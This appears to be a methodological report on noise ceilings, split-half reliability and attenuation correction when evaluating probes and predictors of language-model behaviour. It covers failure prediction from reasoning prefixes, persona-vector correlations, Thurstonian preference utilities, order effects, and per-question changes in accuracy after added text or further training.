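A strong result across questions may reflect nothing specific to the individual run. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reported an AUROC of 0.84 from the first four tokens of reasoning. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, closely reproduced the setup with public data, using 256 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems. The AUROC across problems was 0.85 at the fourth token. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, it was 0.50, and it stayed statistically indistinguishable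 from chance at all ten positions up to token 512.

Across problems, the AUROC fell to about 0.55 by token 32, although the ceiling can only rise as the prefix grows. The ceiling applies to everything in the prefix, but Bulut's probe used only the latest token's activation, which seems to lose information about the problem as the answer proceeds. A second probe, trained after removing each problem's average activation, reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.56 at token 32, so the activations contained a little information about the run.

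For agents that work through many steps, failure prediction improves slowly as the run proceeds. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied 63,657 coding-agent runs of at least ten turns. Their predictor used features of the visible record, such as message lengths and error messages, and its within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Using the same runs throughout matters because otherwise short runs would drop out and the later readings would come from a different population.

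They also found that measuring progress as a percentage of the finished run leaks information about the run's length. A published failure predictor that they rebuilt had an AUROC of 0.63 after 25% of each run, but 0.57 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of input. The 25% point depends on the run's final length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.61. A predictor that has this information can exceed the ceiling for the text it has processed. Afzal and colleagues also used percentages, but accuracy at the 10% mark was lower than before the answer began in five of their six comparisons, so any leak had little visible effect there.

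### Its own outcome or new continuations

A researcher who wants to know whether a particular run will succeed should label each prefix with that run's own outcome. To find out how the model tends to behave from that point on, the researcher has to return to the prefix, sample several continuations and use their average score. The run's own ending is one such continuation, so both labels fit one formula. With

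$$s_t = \frac{\mathrm{E}[V_t(1-V_t)]}{\mathrm{Var}(V_t)},$$

the ceiling for an average of K continuations is √(K/(K+s_t)). In the two-method example, eight continuations raise the ceiling from 0.42 to 0.80 before the answer and from 0.70 to 0.94 after the choice of method.

The choice between single outcomes and resampled averages as labels matters less in training than in testing. Subhnil and colleagues prove that if every prefix is labeled with its run's final outcome, the best possible probe outputs the average continuation value of all prefixes with the same activations. Resampled labels have the same average with less noise, so their main benefit is reducing the amount of training data needed. In testing, a perfect estimate of the continuation value looks much worse against single outcomes than against resampled averages.

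Subhnil and colleagues ran two sizes of the reasoning model Qwen3 on hard mathematics problems and divided the reasoning into steps of at least 400 tokens. They sampled eight continuations, or sixteen in some cases, from the starting point, the first two steps and every second step after that. The continuations showed differences among failed runs that share the same outcome label. Some runs were almost hopeless from the start, some became so partway through, and others could still have succeeded from every point tested.

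A probe trained on final outcomes gave many failed runs at least a 50% chance of success at their last step. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it did so for 81% of the failed runs that became hopeless partway and 47% of those that could still have succeeded, though both kinds have the same final outcome of "wrong".

The researchers also trained a probe on the resampled success rates, but its average absolute error was larger than that of always predicting zero. This baseline can be hard to beat. If more than half of the rates are zero, predicting zero gives the lowest absolute error of any constant guess, even though it doesn't distinguish better prefixes from worse ones.

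With only eight continuations, each label is quite noisy. If the true success rate is 0.2, all eight fail 17% of the time. No single probe located the step at which a run became hopeless better than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels are a major reason, and say that the highest attainable score is unknown. One could estimate it by splitting the continuations in half, locating the step separately with each half, and counting how often the two results agree.

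The continuation value also depends on how much more the model is allowed to write. Bulut sampled four continuations per prefix, or eight in ambiguous cases, with at most 1,024 further tokens of reasoning. Success rates often jumped partway through a solution because the remaining work then fit within the limit. When Bulut compared prefixes with fresh attempts given the same total number of tokens, only one of 178 problem-model pairs met the criteria for a prefix that added value over a fresh attempt.

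Resampling at every token gives the most detail but requires generating millions of tokens per answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to find single tokens that change the outcome. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used it to train linear probes that predict the whole distribution of final answers. The probes' error, measured by KL divergence (zero for a perfect prediction), was 0.11 with activations from Llama 3.2 3B, the model that generated the answers, and 0.19 with activations from another model given the same text. A uniform guess had an error of 1.53.

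This suggests the model's own activations contain more information about its likely answers than the text alone does. But the evidence comes from only ten questions, and the test tokens came from the same answers as the training tokens. Neighboring tokens usually have similar outcome distributions, so errors on new questions would probably be larger.

### When one response supplies both measurements

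Noise can also make a correlation too high when both measurements come from the same rollout, as with an answer's length and correctness. The same happens when activations averaged over a sampled response are correlated with a score for that response. If the model happens to open with a joke, the joke affects both the activations and a judge's rating of playfulness.

Research on *persona vectors* often uses this design. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, and projecting a response's average activation onto it gives a trait score. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) built vectors for 240 traits. It generated responses under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each trait, and a judge model rated how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Each vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations over all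 response tokens. Because these averages pool many responses, the accidents of individual responses mostly cancel. They would not cancel if someone took one response per prompt and correlated its projection with its rating.

Let R_x be the reliability of the projection from one response and R_y the reliability of the rating. Let r_b be the correlation between the two stable averages across prompts, and r_w the correlation between the two accidents within a prompt. Then

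$$r_{\text{same}} = r_b\sqrt{R_xR_y} + r_w\sqrt{(1-R_x)(1-R_y)}, \qquad r_{\text{separate}} = r_b\sqrt{R_xR_y}.$$

The first correlation takes the projection and the rating from the same response, while the second takes them from two different responses to the same prompt. If the reliabilities are equal, the first is a weighted average of r_b and r_w, so it exceeds r_b, the correlation between stable tendencies, whenever r_w is larger than r_b.

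As an example, take reliabilities of 0.5, a stable correlation of 0.40 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.80.

| Responses per prompt | Observed correlation | After Spearman's correction |
|---|---|---|
| One, used for both measurements | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Two, one for each measurement | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Ten, all used for both measurements | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Ten, five for each measurement | 0.33 | 0.40 |

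Spearman's correction makes the first result worse but recovers 0.40 when the responses are separate. Averaging ten shared responses reduces the inflation without removing it. Splitting the same ten responses costs nothing extra, and the researcher can swap the halves and average the two results to lose less precision. (Two scores from a single training run of a network can share accidents in the same way.)

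The 0.60 figure is still appropriate for evaluating a monitor meant to recognize a trait in the response it monitors, but it shouldn't be used to support a claim that prompts with higher projections make the model more playful in general.

Some designs avoid the problem by taking the target from outside the response. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compares persona scores with the trait level, from 1 to 5, that the researchers had specified for each system prompt, so sampling variation in a response cannot change the target. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, take the target from other rollouts. They trained a copy of a reasoning model to read one complete run and forecast how often the model would repeat its answer. They sampled each prompt ten times, and the target for each run was the share of the other valid runs that gave the same answer.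 Including the run itself would have raised its target, because a run always agrees with its own answer.

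## Preference probes trained on noisy pairwise choices

Researchers often measure a language model's preferences by having it choose between two options at a time, then calculating a score for each option from thousands of choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used such scores to look for a direction in the activations that tracks how much a model prefers a task. They studied the open-weight models Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The tasks were prompts from five public collections, including ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests.

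The researchers showed the model two tasks at a time, recorded which one it chose to do, and fitted a number called a *utility* to each task. They then gave the model each task alone and trained a ridge regression probe to predict the task's utility from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probe therefore had no information about the other tasks that each task had been paired with.

An early round of the work trained the probe on 10,000 tasks and evaluated it on 4,000 new ones. The probe's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the new tasks' utilities, and its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which it scored the chosen task higher, was 77%. The October 2026 version of the paper uses 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for testing. In that version, the correlation for Gemma is 0.867, or 0.834 on topics left out of the training data. The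 paper now shows the main probe's pairwise accuracy only on a graph, so 77% is the most recent stated value.

### Fitting a utility to each task

Gilg and colleagues used a *Thurstonian model*, as Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, had done for preferences between states of the world. It assumes that an option's appeal varies from one choice to the next. The appeal of option x is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the option with the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

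$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. Fitting the utilities means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. The mean μ is the option's utility. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, which doesn't affect correlations.

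### How noise enters a fitted utility

The precision of a task's fitted utility depends on the opponents it was compared with as well as on the number of comparisons. Suppose a task has 15 comparisons, about as many as in the early round, and its opponents' utilities are known exactly. Utilities are measured here in units of the standard deviation of the difference between two draws. If the opponents are evenly matched with the task, the standard error of its utility is 0.32. If the task's utility is two units above every opponent's, it wins 98% of the time and the standard error is 0.71, because predictable results give little information about its utility. If utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across tasks, these errors correspond to reliabilities of 0.91 and 0.66. In practice the opponents' utilities are estimates too, and their errors add to the task's own.

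Mazeika and colleagues chose pairs adaptively. Their algorithm starts with random pairs, fits the utilities, and then favors new pairs of options that have similar utilities and few comparisons so far. For 500 options it used 8,965 pairs, or about 36 per option, with 20 answers to each pair. Repeating a pair makes its choice rate more precise, but it can't correct for comparing an option with an unrepresentative set of others.

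Gilg and colleagues refitted Gemma's utilities five times, each time leaving out one source of tasks and every comparison that involved it. Leaving out any of the three largest sources, each about a quarter of the tasks, gave utilities that correlated 0.93 to 0.95 with the original ones. If the original reliability was 0.90, losing a random quarter of the comparisons should have left a correlation of about 0.98. Either the utilities were less reliable than that, or they depend on which tasks each task was compared with, though the remaining tasks may also have had a narrower range of utilities. These correlations are not reliabilities, because each refit shares most of its choices with the original fit.

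A task that wins or loses every comparison has no finite best-fitting utility. Researchers usually solve this with a penalty that shrinks extreme estimates towards the middle, but it shrinks them more for tasks with fewer comparisons. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) describes a common penalty for the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Thurstonian model but uses a logistic curve. With its default setting, the penalty treats a task that won every comparison as if it had won 0.3 fewer. Against opponents of average strength, a task with 5 wins out of 5 then gets a utility of 2.75, while one with 50 out of 50 gets 5.11. For tasks that win 80% of the time, the penalty shrinks the utility by 15% with 5 comparisons and by 2% with 50.

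Shrinking every utility by the same factor would leave all correlations unchanged, but uneven shrinking changes the spacing of the tasks and sometimes their order. It also makes the errors correlate with the true values, whereas Spearman's correction assumes the two are uncorrelated. The correction is therefore only approximate for penalized utilities, especially when some tasks have far fewer comparisons than others.

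### Estimating the reliability of fitted utilities

The split-half method also works for fitted utilities. The researcher randomly splits the pairs into two halves, with each task's comparisons divided about evenly between them, then fits the utilities separately to each half, correlates the two sets, and applies the Spearman–Brown formula. For example, a correlation of 0.82 between halves corresponds to a reliability of 0.90. Splitting the pairs is better than splitting the repeated answers to each pair, which would put the same opponents in both halves, so that any error they cause counts as signal.

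Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, examined this approach with 101 sets of comparisons by human judges. They divided the judges rather than the pairs, which also counts disagreement between people as noise. The median correlation between halves was 0.79. The standard alternative, *scale separation reliability*, uses the standard errors from a single fit:

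$$\frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2},$$

where SD² is the variance of the fitted scores and MSE is the average squared standard error. Its median was 0.91. The two measures agreed more closely after Kinnear and colleagues applied the Spearman–Brown formula to the split-half correlations, although they note that the formula's original justification concerns tests made up of items.

Adaptive pairing inflates the single-fit measure. Among datasets with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, the measure averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. Hamilton and Tawn explain that adaptive pairing can strongly bias the estimated strengths, and this bias raises the apparent reliability. Splitting the adaptively chosen pairs into halves doesn't fully solve the problem, because results in one half helped determine which pairs appear in the other. The safest method is to run the whole procedure twice,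 including the choice of pairs, and correlate the two sets of utilities. This method needs no Spearman–Brown step, because each run has the full number of comparisons.

### What a correlation of 0.867 means

Gilg and colleagues report no split-half reliability for the test utilities, so the table shows what their result would mean at three possible values.

| Reliability of test utilities | Noise ceiling | Corrected correlation | Utility variance the probe misses |
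|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 21% |

The reliability is unlikely to be much below 0.75, because the ceiling would then be lower than the observed correlation. Two checks suggest that it is near the top of the table. In the early round, three new runs with different random seeds gave utilities that correlated 0.94 with the original ones. For the paper, the researchers measured 200 tasks again after telling Gemma "You are a helpful assistant", and the utilities correlated 0.975 with those from the run without this instruction. If the test utilities are equally reliable, the corrected correlation is 0.88 to 0.89 and the probe misses 20–23% of the variance, so most of the error comes from the probe rather than from noise in the utilities. It is unclear whether the test tasks had as many comparisons as the tasks in the reruns.

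Noise may matter more for another result in the paper. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to behave as a sadist and trained a new probe on its choices. That probe's correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.94 for the ordinary model's probe. They attribute the gap partly to a smaller test set and partly to refusals, which add noise to the utilities. A smaller test set makes a correlation less certain but does not systematically lower it. Noisy test utilities could explain the whole gap only if their reliability was 0.57 or less.

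Attenuation can't explain why the ordinary model's probe failed on the sadist. The probe's correlation with the sadist's utilities was −0.10, and correcting for a reliability of 0.57 only changes this to −0.13.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction when it chooses. Adding that direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracting it for the other changed the probability of a choice by up to 0.94. In a small trial with Qwen, the change was 0.06, although Qwen's probe had the higher correlation.

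### The ceiling on pairwise accuracy

If a model chooses task A over task B with probability p, the best possible prediction is the more likely choice, which is right with probability max(p, 1−p). The ceiling on pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\max} = \mathrm{E}[\max(p,1-p)] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{E}\,|p-\tfrac{1}{2}|.$$

The ceiling is 75% if choice probabilities are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, and 82% if they follow a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which puts most of them near 0 or 1. The probe's 77% accuracy is above the first ceiling, so Gemma's choices must be more predictable than the uniform spread implies. Under the Beta distribution, the probe's accuracy is 85% of the way from chance to the ceiling (27 of 32 points).

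In the early round, the fitted utilities agreed with about 87% of choices, and the researchers treated this as the ceiling on the probe's accuracy. The probe covers 73% of the distance from chance to that ceiling. The true ceiling could be lower, because utilities fitted to a set of choices partly fit the noise in them.

The correlation offers a check. Suppose the utilities are normally distributed, the test pairs are random, and all choices have the same noise variance. Let C be the ceiling and r the probe's correlation with the true utilities. The expected accuracy, derived for this report, is

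$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\big(r\,\sin(\pi(C-\tfrac{1}{2}))\big).$$

Correcting the early correlation of 0.86 for a reliability of 0.94 gives r = 0.89. At that correlation, a ceiling of 87% would imply an accuracy of 80%, while the reported accuracy of 77% implies a ceiling of about 82%. The two headline results, a correlation near 0.9 and an accuracy of 77%, can therefore describe the same probe. Adaptive pairing could also explain the lower accuracy, because pairs with similar utilities are harder to predict.

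Estimating this ceiling requires repeated choices, and using only a few makes the estimate too high. Mazeika and colleagues calculated the average of max(p̂, 1−p̂), where p̂ is the observed choice rate over 20 answers. For a simulated model that chose at random, this average was 58.7%, although the true ceiling is 50%. With a single answer per pair, the estimate would always be 100%.

Two independent answers per pair are enough to bound the ceiling. If the two answers agree on a fraction a of pairs, the ceiling lies between a and ½ + √((a−½)/2). This result was also derived for this report. Agreement of 80% would put the ceiling between 80% and 89%.

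The ceiling also depends on what counts as correct. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%, which estimates the ceiling for predicting one answer when the order of the options is unknown. Its fitted utilities could exceed this ceiling, with an accuracy of 92.0%, because Mazeika and colleagues scored them against the majority of 20 answers, which is less noisy than a single answer.

For small models, a low ceiling could hide information in the activations. Mazeika and colleagues found that probes on the smallest Llama models predicted choices little better than chance and concluded that these models had no clear linear encoding of utility. But if a model's choices are nearly random, even a perfect probe will score near 50%. Comparing each probe with its own model's ceiling would distinguish a missing encoding from noisy choices.

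### Order effects

A model may favor whichever option is listed first, or whichever is listed second. Suppose a model is indifferent between two tasks but chooses whichever is listed first 70% of the time. If task A is always listed first, the model will appear to prefer A, and collecting 10,000 answers instead of 100 will only make the estimate of that 70% more precise. Listing each task first in half of the questions gives the correct result of 50%.

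Mazeika and colleagues sampled ten answers for each order of the two options. Critics objected that in several cases the order influenced the answer more than the content did, so the preferences were weak and the utilities might describe something else. The researchers replied that models express indifference in a forced choice by always choosing the same position. For example, GPT-4o always picked option A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first, but not when the amount was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders also improved how well the utilities predicted new choices for many models.

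The better predictions justify averaging, but they are weak evidence that order effects express indifference. An ordinary bias towards one position would produce the same improvement, because averaging cancels it too. *Fragile Preferences* (2025), which studied hiring decisions and choices of room color, also complicates the reply. It found that models favored the first option when all the options were good and later ones when quality was lower, and that order effects can distort the underlying preferences.

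Balancing the order removes the advantage of being listed first, but a strong order effect still makes preferences look weaker. Suppose the model would choose A over B 84% of the time without an order effect, a one-unit difference in the Thurstonian model. If being listed first adds two units, the model chooses A 99.9% of the time when A is first and 16% when it is second. The average is 58%, close to indifference. If the order effect is stronger for some kinds of task than for others, the tasks' utilities will be compressed by different amounts, and collecting more answers won't correct this.

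A second objection came from a critic who reran the code and found that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked a smaller sum of money above a larger one, although the model chose correctly when asked about the two sums directly. One of the researchers replied that such swaps are normal with noisy data, and recalled that utilities fitted to the selected pairs correlated between 0.90 and 0.97 with utilities fitted to all pairs. If the utilities from all pairs were nearly free of noise, squaring these correlations gives reliabilities of 0.81 to 0.94, which are high enough for correlations across hundreds of options but not for ranking two similar options.

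Gilg and colleagues randomized the order separately for each pair, so no kind of task has a consistent advantage. But an individual task can still appear first unusually often or rarely by chance. With 15 comparisons, about 30% of tasks would appear first at most 5 times or at least 10 times. The probe's input is a single task, so it cannot predict this imbalance. Order effects therefore lower its correlation with the utilities. Asking about every pair in both orders would remove this source of noise. If a rerun reuses the same pairs in the same order, the imbalance repeats and inflates the reliability estimate.

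## Predicting changes in accuracy from added context and further training

Sometimes researchers want to predict a change in accuracy, such as which questions a model starts getting wrong when its prompt includes irrelevant text, or which problems it learns to solve with further training. The score is then the difference between two success rates. This difference is usually much less reliable than either rate, so its noise ceiling is lower.

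### Why a difference is noisier than its parts

Suppose a researcher estimates each question's propensity from K rollouts before a change and K rollouts after it. The two sampling errors are independent, so their variances add when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other. The propensities p₁ and p₂ usually have a strong positive correlation, because most questions that were hard before are still hard afterwards. Subtraction removes this common part:

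$$\mathrm{Var}(p_2-p_1) = \mathrm{Var}(p_1)+\mathrm{Var}(p_2)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_1,p_2).$$

If the observed rates have equal variances, reliabilities R₁ and R₂, and a correlation of r₁₂, the reliability of their difference is

$$R_D = \frac{R_1+R_2-2r_{12}}{2-2r_{12}}.$$

*Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) uses this classical formula to criticize before-and-after studies of treatments and courses. The reliability of the difference approaches zero as r₁₂ approaches the average of R₁ and R₂.

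For example, suppose propensities are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 before and after, with 20 rollouts per question each time. Each success rate then has a reliability of 0.91. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their variance is 0.010, while the noise variance of the measured change is 2 × (1/6)/20 = 0.0167. The reliability of the measured change is therefore 0.010/0.0267 = 0.38, and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.61. Raising this reliability to 0.9 would take 300 rollouts per question in each condition, compared with 18 for a single success rate.

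Differences can be measured reliably when true changes vary widely, as Mohiyeddini acknowledges. If the true changes in the example had a standard deviation of 30 points, the reliability would be 0.84.

A large average change in accuracy doesn't make the changes on individual questions reliable. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) discusses the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the color of a word's letters when the word names a different color. One large project replicated the effect in every attempt. An effect replicates easily when it is similar in everyone, but that similarity makes it a poor way to rank people. Similarly, if added text lowered accuracy by exactly 5 points on every question, the effect would be easy to confirm, but the reliability of the changes would be zero.

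### Does irrelevant text affect the same questions in different models?

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam has very hard expert questions, and SimpleQA has factual questions with short answers. Eight models answered each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, using each of ten texts twice.

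Average accuracy usually changed little, but accuracy on some questions rose or fell sharply, partly because of sampling noise. On a question with a propensity of 0.5, the difference between two 20-answer success rates has a standard error of 16 points even if the added text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues measured this noise by resampling the answers given without added text to simulate comparisons with no effect. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the average absolute change was 6.7 points, of which noise alone would produce 2.1. In the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by 36.8 points on average, or 26.2 after subtracting the noise. When the researchers chose the worst tenth using half of the answers and measured accuracy with the other half, the average fall was 29.0 points.

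They then correlated the per-question changes between pairs of models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.02). Either the text affects different questions in different models, or the changes are too noisy to detect an effect the models share.

The reliability of the changes distinguishes between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues estimated it with the split-half method, splitting each model's answers in half both with and without the added text. By Spearman's correction, the observed correlation between two models is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

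The split-half correlations below are from before the Spearman–Brown correction. The last three columns were calculated for this report from the results for individual models.

| Benchmark | Mean split-half correlation | Average factor over all pairs | Smallest factor | True correlation that could still appear as zero in the noisiest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
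| GPQA | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| SimpleQA | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Zhang and colleagues put the attenuation factor for MMLU-Pro at 0.75 or more, so a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as at least 0.22. This bound is correct but slightly cautious, because 0.75 is the reliability of the noisiest model, while the noisiest pair has a factor of 0.76. They also describe the reliabilities on the other benchmarks as comparable, but some models have much lower reliabilities there. On GPQA, the factor for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B is 0.42, so a true correlation of 0.30 would shrink to 0.13.

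The result for the average pair is secure on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. If all pairs have the same true correlation, dividing the confidence intervals by the average factors gives −0.02 to 0.02 for MMLU-Pro and −0.03 to 0.01 for SimpleQA. The evidence for individual pairs is weaker, especially on GPQA, which has only 190 questions. The last column of the table combines the smallest factor with the ordinary uncertainty of a correlation near zero. For the noisiest GPQA pair, an observed correlation of zero would not rule out a true correlation of 0.34.

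Psychologists have used the correction in a similar way. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* examines two difference scores from the same task, one for speed and one for errors. Correcting for reliabilities between 0.46 and 0.66 raises their correlation only from about 0.3 to about 0.5, so unreliable scores do not fully explain why it is low.

Two models can also have something in common when their correlation is zero. On MMLU-Pro, the lists of the 10% most improved questions for two models overlapped by 9% on average, compared with 5% by chance, where overlap is the share of questions on either list that appear on both. The lists of the most degraded questions overlapped by the same amount. Some questions may be unstable for many models but change in different directions. Correlating the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction, would test this.

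### When the predictor and the change use the same answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.4's uncertainty about a question predicts how much the added text changes its accuracy. They measured uncertainty as p̂(1−p̂), where p̂ is the success rate without the added text, and the size of the change as the change squared. When they expressed the change in log-odds, the rank correlation between uncertainty and the squared change was 0.66 across 1,690 questions.

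Much of this correlation comes from using the same answers twice. If a model that is nearly always right happens to get 3 of its 20 answers wrong without added text, both its apparent uncertainty and its apparent change increase. Sampling noise also makes accuracy seem to change on uncertain questions even if the text has no effect, while questions the model always gets right have no such noise.

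To avoid both problems, the researchers divided the answers without added text into three groups and the answers with it into two. They used one group without added text to measure uncertainty and the other four groups to make two separate estimates of the change, d₁ and d₂. The expected value of d₁d₂ is the squared true change because the errors in the two estimates are independent. With this method, the correlation fell to 0.21.

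Smaller groups are also noisier, which explains some of the fall. Zhang and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 0.43 for this comparison, so 0.21 is roughly half of what a perfect relationship would give. Uncertainty was almost unrelated to whether accuracy rose or fell, although the ceiling for that comparison was about 0.55.

### Which problems improve with further training

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, asked whether it is possible to predict, before further training, which problems a model will improve on. The study compares 18 further-trained versions of two small base models, eight of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill) and ten of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (Qwen-Math). Other research groups trained most of these versions by rewarding correct answers, using different data and methods.

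Each trained model answered each competition problem 64 times, and each base model answered it up to 256 times. A problem's *gain* is its success rate after training minus its success rate before. The main analysis covers problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts. There are 156 of these for R1-Distill and 249 for Qwen-Math.

Duan estimated the noise ceiling for the average gain with the split-half method, dividing the training runs instead of the rollouts. Some runs were closely related. For example, Duan had trained two R1-Distill models to imitate a third. With only unrelated runs, the ceiling was 0.89 for R1-Distill (five runs) and 0.90 for Qwen-Math (eight runs).

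Duan also divided the variance in a single run's gains into parts. The last row is the remainder.

| Share of the variance in one run's gains | R1-Distill | Qwen-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Shared between runs | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Sampling noise from 64 rollouts | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Specific to the run | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The ceilings are high even though the shared part is small, because averaging over runs removes most of what is specific to each one. The K/(K+s) rule applies here with runs in place of rollouts. For eight Qwen-Math runs, the shares in the table imply a ceiling of 0.90, which matches Duan's. For five R1-Distill runs, they imply 0.81, below the reported 0.89. This may be because some runs changed success rates much more than others. Such runs dominate the variance shares but have less influence on an average of correlations.

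Runs can also agree just because training taught the model to finish with a clearly marked final answer, which the Qwen-Math base model often failed to do. Duan therefore excluded problems where more than a quarter of the base model's attempts had no final answer. Including those problems raised the shared part of a single run's variance from 0.36 to 0.87.

### Rollouts or training runs as replicates

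The variance shares give very different ceilings depending on what the researcher wants to predict. The first three rows below are this report's calculations from those shares, and the last row gives Duan's ceilings.

| Target of the prediction | Replicate | R1-Distill | Qwen-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of one particular run, 64 rollouts | Rollout | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gains of a new run, 64 rollouts | Training run | 0.53 | 0.60 |
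| Gains of a new run, unlimited rollouts | Training run | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Average gain over the unrelated runs | Training run | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The first ceiling applies to predictions of what a particular training run changed, perhaps from the trained model's activations. Any change that would reappear in new rollouts of that model counts as signal, including the effects of the run's data and random seed. Someone choosing training problems before a new run can't know those effects, so they count as noise. More rollouts barely raise the ceiling for these advance predictions, since sampling noise is only 5–7% of the variance. Only averaging over more runs raises it much, and the target is then the average effect of training. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) suggests averaging only over conditions that the reported result does not name. Here, that would mean averaging over runs for a claim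 about training in general but not for a claim about one named run.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) used rollouts as replicates for ProRL, one of the R1-Distill runs in Duan's study. Yang split the 128 answers to each of 1,060 competition problems into two halves and gave each half its own set of base-model answers to keep the errors separate. For each half, Yang calculated how far each problem's success rate after training was from the typical rate for problems of the same initial difficulty. These deviations had a correlation of 0.89 between the halves.

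Two of the problems show how stable the deviations can be. The base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one problem in 53 of 64 attempts in one half and 52 of 64 in the other, and it never solved the second problem. Yang notes that this is variation between problems for one trained model and does not measure variation between training seeds. Duan's comparison with the other runs suggests that their shared pattern accounts for about 63% of the variance in ProRL's gains, but only 16% of the variance in the gains of another run, Open-RS3.

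Differences between training runs can also be mostly sampling noise. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained one small model five times, changing only the random seed. They listed the problems each trained model solved in at most 10% of 32 attempts. Lists from different seeds overlapped by 75.1%, while two lists from separate sets of attempts by the same trained model overlapped by 79.8%. Resampling alone produced about 81% of the disagreement (20.2 of 24.9 points).

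Sampling noise accounted for much less of the variation in Duan's study, but the runs there differed in data and method as well as seed, and each had twice as many rollouts. Chakma and colleagues also used a cutoff, so one extra correct answer could move a problem off the list. A ceiling estimated from agreement between runs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the runs differed.

### How much is predictable before training

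Duan tested seven signals available before training, including the base model's success rate, the probability it assigns to a correct solution, and the success rate of a larger model from the same family. Computing the likelihood-based signals requires a correct solution, so this analysis uses the 127 R1-Distill and 191 Qwen-Math problems that the larger model had solved.

The larger model's success rate was the best single signal for both base models, correlating with the average gain at 0.52 for R1-Distill and 0.45 for Qwen-Math. The base model's own success rate correlated at only 0.19 and 0.29. Combining all the signals did not improve on the best one.

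Duan divides the squared correlation by the reliability to get the share of explainable variance. The ceilings for these problems, using all runs, were 0.95 and 0.91, which gives

$$\frac{0.52^2}{0.95^2} = 0.30 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.45^2}{0.91^2} = 0.24.$$

The best signal therefore reaches about half the correlation ceiling but accounts for less than a third of the explainable variance. When the target was accuracy after training instead of the gain, the signals captured 0.54 and 0.58. Accuracy is easier to predict because it partly reflects how well the base model did on each problem.

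The gains from another run were a better predictor than the larger model's success rate. When Duan used the gains of one existing run from a different family to predict a single new run, the average correlation was 0.52 for R1-Distill and 0.34 for Qwen-Math. With the larger model's success rate as the predictor, the correlations reached 0.38 and 0.22.

### One baseline for every run

These comparisons share a source of error, because Duan subtracts the same base success rate from every run's result. If the base model's measured success rate on a problem happens to fall 3 points below its propensity, every run appears to gain 3 extra points on that problem. Averaging more runs does not remove the error, and the split-half method counts it as agreement between the halves.

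Let T be the variance of the true shared gains, B the noise variance of the baseline, and W the variance of everything else in one run's gains. The reliability estimated from n runs with one baseline is then

$$\frac{T+B}{T+B+W/n}.$$

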